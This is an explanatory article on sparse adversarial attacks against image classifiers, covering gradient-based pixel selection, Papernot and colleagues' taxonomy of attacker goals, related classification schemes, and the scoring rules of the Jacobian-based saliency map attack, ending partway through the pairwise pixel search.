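# Choosing which pixels to change: gradient-based feature selection in targeted adversarial attacks, and the classification of attackers' goals

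## Image classifiers, gradients and changes to a few pixels

An adversarial attack alters an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Most attacks shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Sparse attacks change only a few pixels, but usually by a large amount. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes these changes as visible but not altering the image's content. It adds that in some fields, such as malware detection, the data lets an attacker modify only a limited number of input features.

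An attacker who can change only ten of an image's thousand pixels has to choose which ten. Since 2015, one family of attacks has made that choice using gradients, the derivatives that show how strongly each input value affects each of the model's outputs. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), posted online in November 2015, introduced the first of these attacks, which later authors call the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The paper also classifies attackers by their goals, which range from lowering a classifier's confidence to forcing it to output a specific wrong label.

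Image classifiers remain vulnerable to these attacks. A review by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, found that most defences have been tested but not proven to work, and that stronger attacks have broken many of them.

### From pixels to a label

Computers commonly store the brightness of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. A grey-scale image with h rows and w columns becomes a list, or vector, of h × w numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each number in the vector is one input feature.

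A classifier is a function from that vector to one score per class. In a neural network the function is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer before the end produces the logits, raw scores that can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

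The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax keeps the order of the logits.

During training, a program repeatedly computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gets its training images wrong, and moves the network's weights in the direction that lowers it. The attacks described here all happen after training, when the weights are fixed and the attacker changes only the image.

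### Gradients and the Jacobian

The derivative of a network output, such as the logit for "ostrich", with respect to one input feature is the rate at which that output rises as the feature rises and everything else stays fixed. The gradient of the logit is the list of these derivatives for all the features. The Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative, is a table of the gradients for all the classes. They stress that it contains derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input, whereas ordinary training uses derivatives of the cost with respect to the weights.

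A toy classifier with two inputs and three classes shows what the table contains. Let its logits be

- class A: 2x₁
- class B: x₁ + x₂
- class C: 4x₁x₂

and let the input be x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.25. The outputs and their derivatives at that point are:

| Class | Logit | Probability | Slope of logit in x₁ | Slope of logit in x₂ | Slope of probability in x₁ | Slope of probability in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
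| A | 1.00 | 0.42 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | −0.11 | 0.30 |

The label is A, and the attacker may change one input. Which input is worth changing depends on the target class. If the target is C, the attacker can raise x₂, because its slopes favour C over both other classes. Raising x₂ to 0.6 gives logits of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for A, B and C, so the label becomes C. If the target is B, x₂ is the wrong input, but lowering x₁ to 0 works. A's logit falls twice as fast as B's, and the logits end at 0, 0.25 and 0.

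A gradient also describes a function only near the point where it is computed. If both changes are made at once, the slopes in the table predict logits of 0, 0.6 and 0.7, which would give the label C. The actual logits are 0, 0.6 and 0, so the label is B. The prediction is wrong because the slope of C's logit with respect to x₂ was 2 when x₁ was 0.5, but drops to 0 when x₁ is 0.

The last two columns matter because some attacks differentiate logits and others differentiate probabilities. Raising x₂ does not change the logit of A, but the probability of A drops steeply because the probabilities of the other classes rise and the total must stay at 1. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used raw scores rather than probabilities to avoid this effect when generating images to represent a class.

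### Measuring a change

The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, entry by entry. Every entry of the altered image must still lie between 0 and 1, or it would not be an image. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common ways to measure its size:

- L0 counts the entries that changed, however much they changed.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: square the changes, add them up and take the root.
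- L-infinity is the largest change to any single entry.

L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves its count the same, but researchers treat it as one. The measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Adding 0.01 to each of the 784 pixels of a small grey-scale image gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 0.28 and an L-infinity of 0.01. Switching a single pixel from black to white gives an L0 of 1, while L2 and L-infinity are both 1.0, the largest value L-infinity can take. Sparse attacks keep L0 low and mostly leave the other two unconstrained. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three matches human perception exactly.

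On colour images, L0 is ambiguous because it can count either changed pixels or changed colour values. An attack that turns a pixel from (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) into (0, 1, 1) changes one pixel but three colour values. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and see little sense in a rule that lets an attacker alter a pixel's red but not its green. By their account, the JSMA counts colour values. Croce and colleagues treat the two limits as separate problems whose results are "not directly comparable". A limit of 50 pixels allows up to 150 changed colour values, while 50 changed colour values can be spread over 50 pixels, one in each, or concentrated in 17.

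### The three test datasets

Nearly all the results on sparse attacks come from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Image size | Pixels | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224, colour | 50,176 | 150,528 | 1,000 |

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that the original images were pure black and white and that resizing introduced the grey levels, so most pixels are still nearly black or nearly white. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, in classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that each image is stored as 1,024 red values, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue. The most used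 part of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers resize these photographs to suit the network. Croce and colleagues use 224 by 224 pixels, and the Inception v3 network that Carlini and Wagner attack takes 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values.

The Jacobian grows with both the image size and the number of classes, so moving to ImageNet enlarges it by more than the increase in image size alone. It has 7,840 entries for an MNIST digit, 30,720 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150 million for an ImageNet photograph at the smaller size. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, computes the gradient for one class per pass, so the full Jacobian takes ten passes on MNIST and a thousand on ImageNet.

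### What the attacker can see

Computing an exact gradient requires the network's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, while one with black-box access can only submit images and read the network's outputs. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, also include the training data in what a white-box attacker knows. So does NIST, which puts an attacker with the weights but without the data in an intermediate, "gray-box" category. Work on sparse attacks mostly uses a looser definition. For example, Croce and colleagues class as white-box the JSMA, which uses the architecture and weights but not the training data.

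White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case.

Black-box attackers can still obtain gradient information indirectly. If the system returns scores, they can change one value slightly, query again and divide the change in the score by the change in the value. Repeating this for every value in one ImageNet photograph takes 150,528 extra queries, whereas Croce and colleagues allow most of the black-box attacks in their ImageNet tests 10,000. Other estimation methods need fewer queries. Attackers can also train a substitute network, attack it with full access, and hope the adversarial example also fools the real target. If the system returns only a label, attackers have less information, but NIST lists several methods they can use.

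### From every pixel to a few

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces early examples to work on spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues with applying gradient-based optimisation to the problem in 2013. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper by Szegedy's group, coined the term "adversarial examples". The group looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 length that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label, and found hardly visible ones for every image they tried. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich.

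Whether a perturbation fools a classifier depends far more on its direction than on its size. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy to zero with perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square), while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person but left accuracy at 51%. A smaller network also misclassified 20.3% of the images altered to fool another network, but made no errors on images with larger amounts of random noise.

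Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation and a much faster attack. Suppose a score is a plain weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Move every input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, and the score rises by ε × m × n. With 784 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 and an ε of 0.1, that is 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of the scale. Networks, they argued, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes the gradient of the cost with respect to the image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds

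ε × sign(gradient of the cost)

to the image in one step. With an ε of 0.25 it made a simple softmax classifier err on 99.9% of MNIST test images, and with 0.1 it made a convolutional network err on 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet they showed a changed label with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

The method discards the size of each gradient entry, which a sparse attacker needs. Simonyan and colleagues had already used those sizes to show which parts of a picture a classifier relied on. They computed the gradient of one class score and drew its absolute value at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour entries. The resulting saliency map takes a single backward pass to compute. The maps followed objects well enough to help locate them. In a 2013 ImageNet contest, a system built on them had a 46.4% error rate in drawing boxes around objects,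 compared with 29.9% for the winner, although its network had learned from labels alone, without boxes. Simonyan and colleagues also noted that the map can be read as showing which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the ...".

That reading is close to instructions for an attack. Papernot and colleagues cite these maps as the starting point for their adversarial saliency maps, which score pixels by how useful they are to an attacker. An explanatory map alone is not enough because it covers only one class, while an attacker has to get one class's score above all the others. It also uses absolute values, which don't show whether to increase or decrease a pixel's value.

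If the score were a weighted sum of the inputs, the attacker could change the k inputs with the largest gains, where raising input i to 1 adds wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) to the score and lowering it to 0 adds −wᵢxᵢ. In a real network, each change can alter the value of the others, as in the toy example. Gradients are also least reliable for large changes, which are the kind sparse attacks make. Trying every combination is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 image offers about 3 × 10²³ ways to pick ten pixels, so the attacker still has to work out from the gradients which few pixels to change.

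## What an attacker may want: from lower confidence to a chosen wrong label

As the toy classifier showed, which inputs are worth changing depends on the result the attacker wants. Papernot and colleagues set out the possible goals before describing their attack. They consider only attacks on a trained network, and only those that target its "integrity", meaning whether its labels are right.

### The four goals

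Papernot and colleagues define each goal in a sentence, and these definitions are written in symbols in the table below. The original image is x, which the network correctly assigns to the source class s. The attacker's image is x*, the target class is t, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives class i.

| Goal | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | pₛ(x*) < pₛ(x) | The probability of "stop sign" falls from 0.90 to 0.55 |
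| Misclassification | pⱼ(x*) > pₛ(x*) for some class j other than s | The stop sign gets any other label |
| Targeted misclassification | pₜ(x*) > pⱼ(x*) for every other class j, where x* can be any image | A pattern of speckles gets the label "speed limit" |
| Source/target misclassification | pₜ(x*) > pⱼ(x*) for every other class j, where x* is an altered copy of x and t differs from s | The altered stop sign gets the label "speed limit" |

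Targeted and source/target misclassification both require the network to output a label the attacker has chosen, and differ only in the input the attacker starts from. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one attacker creates a set of speckles that the network classifies as a digit, while another adds a few speckles to an existing digit so that the network classifies it as a different one.

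Papernot and colleagues classify the images of Szegedy and colleagues as source/target misclassification, since each began as a photograph of something else, such as the vehicle that a network labelled an "ostrich". They classify the "fooling images" of Nguyen and colleagues as targeted misclassification. People cannot recognise anything in these images, but a network labels them with high confidence, as when it labelled one noise-filled picture a television. A fooling image has no source class. It also does not fit well with Papernot and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as inputs that people still classify correctly, because a person has no correct label to give it.

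Later papers mostly drop the distinction between targeted misclassification and source/target misclassification. Carlini and Wagner use "targeted attack" to mean an attack that starts from a given image and stays close to it, which was earlier called source/target misclassification. The JSMA is a targeted attack in this later sense.

### Whether the goals form a ladder

In their diagram of threats, Papernot and colleagues arrange the goals along an axis marked "increasing complexity". An attacker who reaches one goal has sometimes, but not always, also reached the goals below it.

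Source/target misclassification implies both misclassification and targeted misclassification. If the network labels an altered stop sign "speed limit", it has misclassified the sign, and the attacker has an image that gets the label "speed limit" but does not show a speed limit sign. Targeted misclassification does not imply misclassification in the sense of a changed label, because a fooling image had no original label to change. Nor does misclassification imply targeted misclassification, since a misclassified stop sign may get any other label.

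An attack can also cause misclassification without reducing confidence. Suppose the probabilities of three classes are (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) and an attack changes them to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05). The label moves from the first class to the second, even though the first class's probability rose by 0.05. If "confidence" instead means the probability of whichever label the network outputs, it also rose, from 0.40 to 0.50.

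An attack can change the label without lowering the original class's probability only if that probability started below 0.5, because the original class must hold less than half of the total once another class is ahead. The margin, which is the logit of the original class minus the highest other logit, always falls when the label changes. The difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so if the original class goes from 0.40 to 0.45 while another goes from 0.35 to 0.50, the margin falls from ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.13 to ln(0.45/0.50) = −0.11. If confidence reduction were defined as a smaller margin, misclassification would imply it.

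Taken literally, even a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 is confidence reduction, so the goal matters in practice only when the system treats low-confidence inputs differently. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) examines such a system, the spam filter SpamBayes. The filter has a third label, "unsure", and users still see the messages that get it, so a spammer can succeed by making the filter unsure about a message, without getting it accepted as legitimate.

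With a strict enough threshold, lowering confidence becomes a more demanding goal than misclassification. If a network has ten classes and the attacker pushes the source class below a probability of 0.1, some other class must be above 0.1, so the network has misclassified the image.

With two classes there is only one wrong label, so targeted and untargeted attacks on a given image are the same. Misclassification also always lowers the probability of the original class, because that probability must have started at 0.5 or more.

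The same logic applies to effort. For a given image, let nₜ be the smallest number of pixels an attacker must change to reach class t. The smallest number for an untargeted attack is the lowest nₜ among the wrong classes, so a targeted attack can never need fewer changes than an untargeted one. Carlini and Wagner similarly describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, though often less accurate, way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. The rule holds for true minima, but practical attacks only approximate these, so in an experiment a weak untargeted attack can change more pixels than a good targeted one.

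### What the attacker knows

The second axis of the diagram is the attacker's knowledge. Papernot and colleagues distinguish five levels, which they order "loosely" from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

- **Training data and network architecture.** The attacker has the training data, the training algorithm and its loss function, and the complete network.
- **Network architecture.** The attacker has the complete network but not the data. "Architecture" here includes the weights as well as the layout of the layers.
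- **Training data.** The attacker can collect data from the same distribution as the training set, but does not know the network's design, so a likely attack goes through a substitute network.
- **Oracle.** The attacker can submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps only a limited number of times. Papernot and colleagues compare this to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, in which a codebreaker picks messages and sees them encrypted.
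- **Samples.** The attacker has pairs of inputs and outputs but cannot choose the inputs. Papernot and colleagues expect such pairs to be useful only in very large quantities.

The JSMA belongs to the network architecture level.

The ordering is only loose. An attacker with the weights can compute the output for any input, and so can do everything an oracle attacker can. An oracle attacker can likewise collect samples. But an attacker with similar training data cannot see the real network's outputs, and an oracle attacker may have no data, so neither is clearly stronger.

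*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, instead splits the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features that the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. Knowledge of the features is only implicit in the five levels, but even a "black-box" attacker must have some idea of which features matter. For example, adding code that never runs to a malicious program will not fool a detector that only watches what programs do. Every attacker of an image network has this knowledge, because the features are the pixels.

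### Turning a goal into a loss

A gradient attack cannot work on the conditions in the table directly. Under most small changes to an image the label stays the same, and then it suddenly jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the image approaches the goal. Common choices, with zᵢ for the logit of class i, are:

| Goal | Quantity to make as small as possible |
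|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | log pₛ |
| Misclassification | zₛ minus the highest other logit (the margin) |
| Targeted or source/target misclassification | −log pₜ, or the highest logit among the other classes minus zₜ |

Many untargeted attacks use the quantity in the first row. The fast gradient sign method, for example, raises the cross-entropy loss of the true class, −log pₛ. Raising this loss usually changes the label too, but the two goals are different. In the three-class example, the successful attack lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.80, so an attacker who judged images by cross-entropy would prefer the original. The same attacker would prefer (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to both, because it raises the loss to 1.08, even though it does not change the label. The margin correctly ranks the successful attack above this result.

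The targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes, uses the loss of the target class and reverses the sign:

x* = x − ε × sign(gradient of the loss for class t)

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains the two signs in terms of training. Raising the loss on the true label amounts to "undoing training", while lowering the loss on the target label treats the image and its wrong label as a training pair.

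Biggio and Roli give one formula, based on the gap between class scores, for attackers who want any error and those who want a particular one. To cause any error, the attacker maximises the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, and to cause a particular error, the target's score minus the highest score of any other class. Both attackers must keep the perturbation within a size limit and each feature between a lower and an upper bound. Setting both bounds of a pixel to its current value prevents it from changing, which can confine an attack to one part of the picture.

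Attacks with the same goal can perform very differently depending on the loss. Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives for targeted attacks. Each is meant to reach zero or less exactly when the network outputs the target class. The attack minimises the length of the perturbation plus a constant c times the objective, and they searched for the value of c that gives the shortest successful perturbation. For three of the objectives on MNIST, the results below give the mean L2 length of the successful perturbations and the share of attacks that succeeded.

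| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the target | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Gap between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |

The short perturbations in the middle row are misleading, because the average leaves out the images on which the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, but in their results it always succeeded, with perturbations about a quarter longer than those from the logit gap. The probability gap failed on more than half of the random targets.

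They attribute the weakness of cross-entropy and one other objective to the softmax. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, but its probability stays nearly flat and then rises sharply. They report an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore about a million times too large later, and the attack then moves rapidly towards the target class without keeping the perturbation small.

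The comparison covers only L2 length, so it does not show which loss is best for an attacker trying to change as few pixels as possible. The JSMA scores pixels directly, using the gradients of the target class and of the other classes, instead of minimising a loss of this kind.

### Picking the target

A researcher testing an attack has no reason to prefer a particular wrong label, as a real attacker would, and so needs a rule for choosing the target. That rule strongly affects the results. In the bottom row of the table above, the hardest targets need perturbations about three times as long as the easiest, for the same network and attack.

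The three columns follow the rules that Carlini and Wagner use. For the average case, they pick one wrong label at random. For the best and worst cases, they attack every wrong label, then report the easiest or the hardest. The best case also includes images that the network already gets wrong, which need no change. With an 80% accurate classifier, those are a fifth of the images.

ImageNet has 999 wrong labels per image, and attacking all of them takes a lot of computation, so Carlini and Wagner try 100 random targets. A sample of 100 will often miss the easiest and hardest labels, so their ImageNet results tend to understate the gap between the best and worst cases.

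Another common rule is to target the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this rule for ImageNet, where many classes are similar. More than a hundred are dog breeds, so an untargeted attack may only change one breed to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack causes a more striking mistake, such as labelling a dog as an airplane. The same paper describes untargeted attacks as sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten distinct classes each.

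The least-likely rule takes one run per image, but the class it picks may not be the hardest to reach, because a low starting probability does not show how quickly that probability will rise. In the toy classifier, C has the lowest probability, but raising x₂ by just over 0.25 is enough to reach it, and reaching B takes an equally large change to x₁.

### Other ways to classify attacks

Researchers had been classifying attacks on machine learning for years before Papernot and colleagues did so. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, complain that work on deep networks often overlooks the earlier scheme of Barreno and colleagues, which first appeared in 2006. In its 2010 form the scheme has three axes:

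- **Influence.** Causative attacks tamper with the training data. Exploratory attacks leave training alone.
- **Security violation.** Integrity attacks get harmful inputs past the classifier (false negatives). Availability attacks make it block harmless ones (false positives).
- **Specificity.** Targeted attacks concern a particular input. Indiscriminate attacks concern a broad class of inputs.

All four of the later goals fall under exploratory attacks. The violation axis also describes the harm, which the four goals leave out. Turning "spam" into "legitimate" and turning "legitimate" into "spam" are both source/target misclassification, but Barreno and colleagues treat them as different attacks with different beneficiaries. A virus author wants to get past a filter, while an unscrupulous merchant may want the filter to block a competitor's customers. Barreno and colleagues therefore use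 "integrity" more narrowly than Papernot and colleagues, who apply it to any wrong label.

This clarity depends on having only two classes, harmful and harmless. Barreno and colleagues leave problems with more classes to future work and note that the analysis of errors does not extend easily to such problems. No digit in MNIST is harmful, so the violation axis cannot classify an attack that makes a model label a 3 as an 8.

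Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, keep the three axes and add privacy, which covers attackers who want to extract confidential information from the model. They also broaden availability to cover attacks that cause so many errors of either kind that the system becomes unusable. In one example, an attacker emails a victim large parts of the dictionary. Once the victim's spam filter has learned from these messages, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. This goal cannot be expressed as a condition on the model's output for one altered input.

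In these older schemes, a "targeted" attack is one on particular inputs. In work on adversarial examples, it is one that aims at a particular wrong label. The two meanings are independent, as a face-recognition system shows:

| | Any wrong name will do | One chosen wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| **One person's face** | An intruder avoids recognition | An intruder passes as the director |
| **Everyone's face** | The system misnames everybody | The system names everybody as the director |

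Barreno and colleagues use "targeted" for the top row, while Carlini and Wagner use it for the right-hand column. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) proposed separate names for the two meanings. They kept "attack specificity" for the rows and introduced "error specificity" for the columns, where an error is "specific" or "generic", because misclassification is ambiguous when there are several wrong classes. Biggio and Roli adopt the same terms, but the confusion persists. *Divided We Fall* (2025), on a defence against adversarial attacks, defines targeted attacks by their inputs and untargeted attacks as those that aim for any misclassification, mixing the two conventions.

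The rows also matter for sparse attacks, because the four goals do not distinguish between an attacker who picks new pixels for each image and one who looks for a single perturbation that disrupts the classification of most images. The first attacks particular inputs, while the second has a broader aim.

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. Many papers look for the smallest change that reaches one of the three misclassification goals, which only require a wrong class, or the chosen one, to be slightly ahead. But an attacker who may change a certain amount has every reason to use all of it and make the network as confident as possible in the wrong label. Minimal changes show how sensitive a model is. To assess its security, Biggio and Roli recommend allowing larger and larger changes and plotting how accuracy falls.

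The newest edition of NIST's classification, from March 2025, sorts attacks on predictive models by three objectives: availability, integrity and privacy. It also lists six attacker capabilities, including control over the training data, the test data, the model and its source code. It places adversarial examples under integrity, as "evasion" attacks, which can be targeted or untargeted. One early physical attack it describes used printed spectacle frames, made by Sharif and colleagues, that let the wearer either evade a face-recognition system or pass as someone else. The index of attacks has no separate entry for lowering a model's confidence.

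NIST mainly extends the coverage of the earlier schemes. Biggio and Roli's 2017 table has no entry for attackers who control only test data and want to disrupt availability. NIST lists energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to submit inputs. These attacks make a model slow or costly to run, so they can succeed even when every label is correct.

The four goals remain useful alongside these schemes because only Papernot and colleagues distinguish between an attacker who starts from a given image and one who can invent an image freely. This distinction is essential for sparse attacks, since changed pixels can be counted only by comparison with an original image.

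### When every pixel gets a label

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. An attack can change only some of these labels, so misclassification is a matter of degree. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's goal as changing the largest possible share of the labels while altering at most a fixed number of pixels. The attack uses only the model's output labels, not its gradients.

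Some older sparse attacks start from a successful adversarial example and then undo as many changes as they can. To apply these attacks to segmentation, Song and colleagues had to define success, so they set a minimum share of labels that must differ from the originals.

An attack that adds changes step by step also has to keep track of the labels it has already changed. At each step, a wrong label can stay as it is, return to the original, or switch to a different wrong label, while an intact label can become wrong. Song and colleagues measure the progress of a step by counting the newly wrong labels and subtracting the restored ones. If five labels become wrong, five return to the original and five switch between wrong labels, the result is zero. Counting every changed label would give 15, even though the number of wrong labels is the same as before.

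Their attack compares labels with the model's own original output, because the attacker does not have the true labels. A pixel whose label changes from wrong to right therefore counts as a success. The final evaluation uses the true labels and measures mean intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area where a class's predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. The two measures can give different results. If a pedestrian fills 1% of a picture, relabelling all of those pixels changes only 1% of the labels but cuts the pedestrian IoU to zero, whereas relabelling as many pixels of a wide road would barely affect the road IoU.

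On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the attack lowered the DeepLabv3 model's mean IoU from 0.798 to 0.101 by altering 3.33% of the pixels. The SETR model's mean IoU fell less, from 0.780 to 0.481, with 3.89% of the pixels altered.

These are untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, the attacker would have to choose a wrong label for every pixel, or for every pixel in a chosen region, such as "road" wherever there is a pedestrian. The attacker would also have to decide whether the rest of the picture should keep its labels, a choice that does not arise when the whole image has a single label.

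## How the Jacobian-based saliency map attack chooses pixels

The JSMA computes how each output of the network changes with each pixel, scores the pixels by how much changing them should help the target class, changes the highest-scoring ones, and repeats these steps on the altered image. Papernot and colleagues first demonstrate the use of derivatives on a network small enough that its output can be plotted.

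### A network that computes AND

The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. Papernot and colleagues trained it to compute the logical AND of its inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. The correct output is 1 for (0.8, 0.6) and 0 for (0.7, 0.3).

At the point (1, 0.37), the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. At (1, 0.43), it outputs 0.95, which rounds to 1, but the correct answer is still 0 because the second input still rounds to 0. The output rises by 0.84 over a distance of 0.06, an average slope of 14.

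The network has learned to switch from 0 to 1 when the second input is near 0.4, while the rounding rule switches at 0.5. The adversarial example lies between these two thresholds. The derivative with respect to the second input, plotted over all possible inputs, forms a steep ridge along the line where the network switches and is small elsewhere, so an attacker can use it to find where a slight change in input will change the output. Papernot and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are harder to find from (1, 0) than from (1, 0.4), and that inputs in flat regions are "more immune" to manipulation.

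That conclusion holds for small changes, but a sparse attacker can make large ones. Moving the second input from 0 to 0.43 also produces the error and changes just one input. The derivative at (1, 0) barely reflects this because the ridge is too far away.

### The forward derivative

For a network with many outputs, Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian layer by layer, starting from the image. Let Hₖ be the outputs of layer k, Wₖ its weights, bₖ its constants and f its non-linear function, with derivative f′. The chain rule gives the response of layer k to input i from the response of the layer before it:

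∂Hₖ/∂xᵢ = f′(WₖHₖ₋₁ + bₖ) × (Wₖ ∂Hₖ₋₁/∂xᵢ)

In the input layer, the derivative of input i with respect to itself is 1, and the derivative of every other input with respect to input i is 0. Applying the formula to each layer in turn gives the derivatives of the outputs. The method requires a network without loops whose neurons have differentiable activation functions.

The name "forward derivative" comes from this order of calculation, but the result is the ordinary Jacobian. Working backwards from the outputs multiplies the same factors in a different order and gives the same numbers. *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains that the forward method takes a number of passes proportional to the number of inputs, while the backward method takes a number proportional to the number of outputs. For an MNIST classifier, that means 784 forward passes or 10 backward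 ones. The backward method has to store intermediate results, which *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) names as its main drawback, but it is far more efficient overall for image classifiers. The attack libraries CleverHans and adversarial-attacks-pytorch both compute the JSMA's "forward" derivative with one backward pass per class.

Papernot and colleagues describe forward derivatives as much more powerful than the gradients of earlier attacks. The advantage comes from having a separate row of the Jacobian for each output, not from the direction in which the derivatives are computed. Earlier attacks differentiated a loss, which combines all the outputs into one number, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. An attacker who has the separate rows can still choose how to combine them.

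### Scoring a single pixel

The JSMA combines the rows into two numbers per pixel. For a target class t:

- αᵢ is the derivative of the target's output with respect to pixel i.
- βᵢ is the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs with respect to pixel i.

There is one adversarial saliency map for pixels to increase and another for pixels to decrease:

| Map | Score is zero if | Score otherwise |
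|---|---|---|
| Increasing pixels | αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0 | −αᵢ × βᵢ |
| Decreasing pixels | αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0 | −αᵢ × βᵢ |

In the first map, the condition on αᵢ excludes pixels that would lower the target's output if the attacker brightened them. The condition on βᵢ excludes pixels that would raise the total of the other outputs. The remaining pixels have αᵢ ≥ 0 and βᵢ ≤ 0, so the minus sign makes the product positive or zero. Darkening a pixel has the opposite effect on the outputs, so the second map reverses both conditions.

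Because the score is a product, it is highest for pixels that strongly raise the target's output and also strongly lower the other classes' outputs. A pixel with an α of 10 and a β of 0 scores zero, although brightening it would raise the target's output faster than most other choices. Papernot and colleagues describe the score more loosely, saying that a high value marks a pixel that raises the target, lowers the other classes significantly, or does both.

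Because β is a sum, it also doesn't show which of the other classes rise and which fall. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 and the source class's at a rate of 2, and lowers the logit of a third, irrelevant class at a rate of 4. Then α is 1 and β is −2, so the pixel qualifies with a score of 2. But the source class, which the target has to overtake, increases its lead. This cannot happen with two classes, because β is then the derivative of the only other class's logit. *ARMOR* (2026) uses the JSMA in this two-class setting, as part of a system that combines several attacks, and tests it on classifiers that label images real or fake.

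### Why the attack searches for pairs

Few single pixels pass both tests. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, call the maps "overly strict" for individual pixels, because the sum over the other classes often has the wrong sign. In the three-class toy classifier from the start of this account, raising x₂ can change the label from A to C, but x₂ still fails when C is the target. At the starting point, the logits of A, B and C have slopes of 0, 1 and 2 in x₂, so α is 2 and β is 0 + 1 = 1. C's logit rises faster than either of the others, but x₂ fails because the test requires the other two slopes to have a negative sum.

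Papernot and colleagues loosen the test by scoring two pixels together. For pixels p and q, they add the derivatives before applying the conditions:

α = αₚ + α_q

β = βₚ + β_q

For an increasing attack, a pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative, and the attack takes the qualifying pair with the largest value of −α × β. In their worked example, neither pixel qualifies alone:

| | α | β | Qualifies? | Score |
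|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | No, β is positive | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | No, α is negative | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes | 26.55 |

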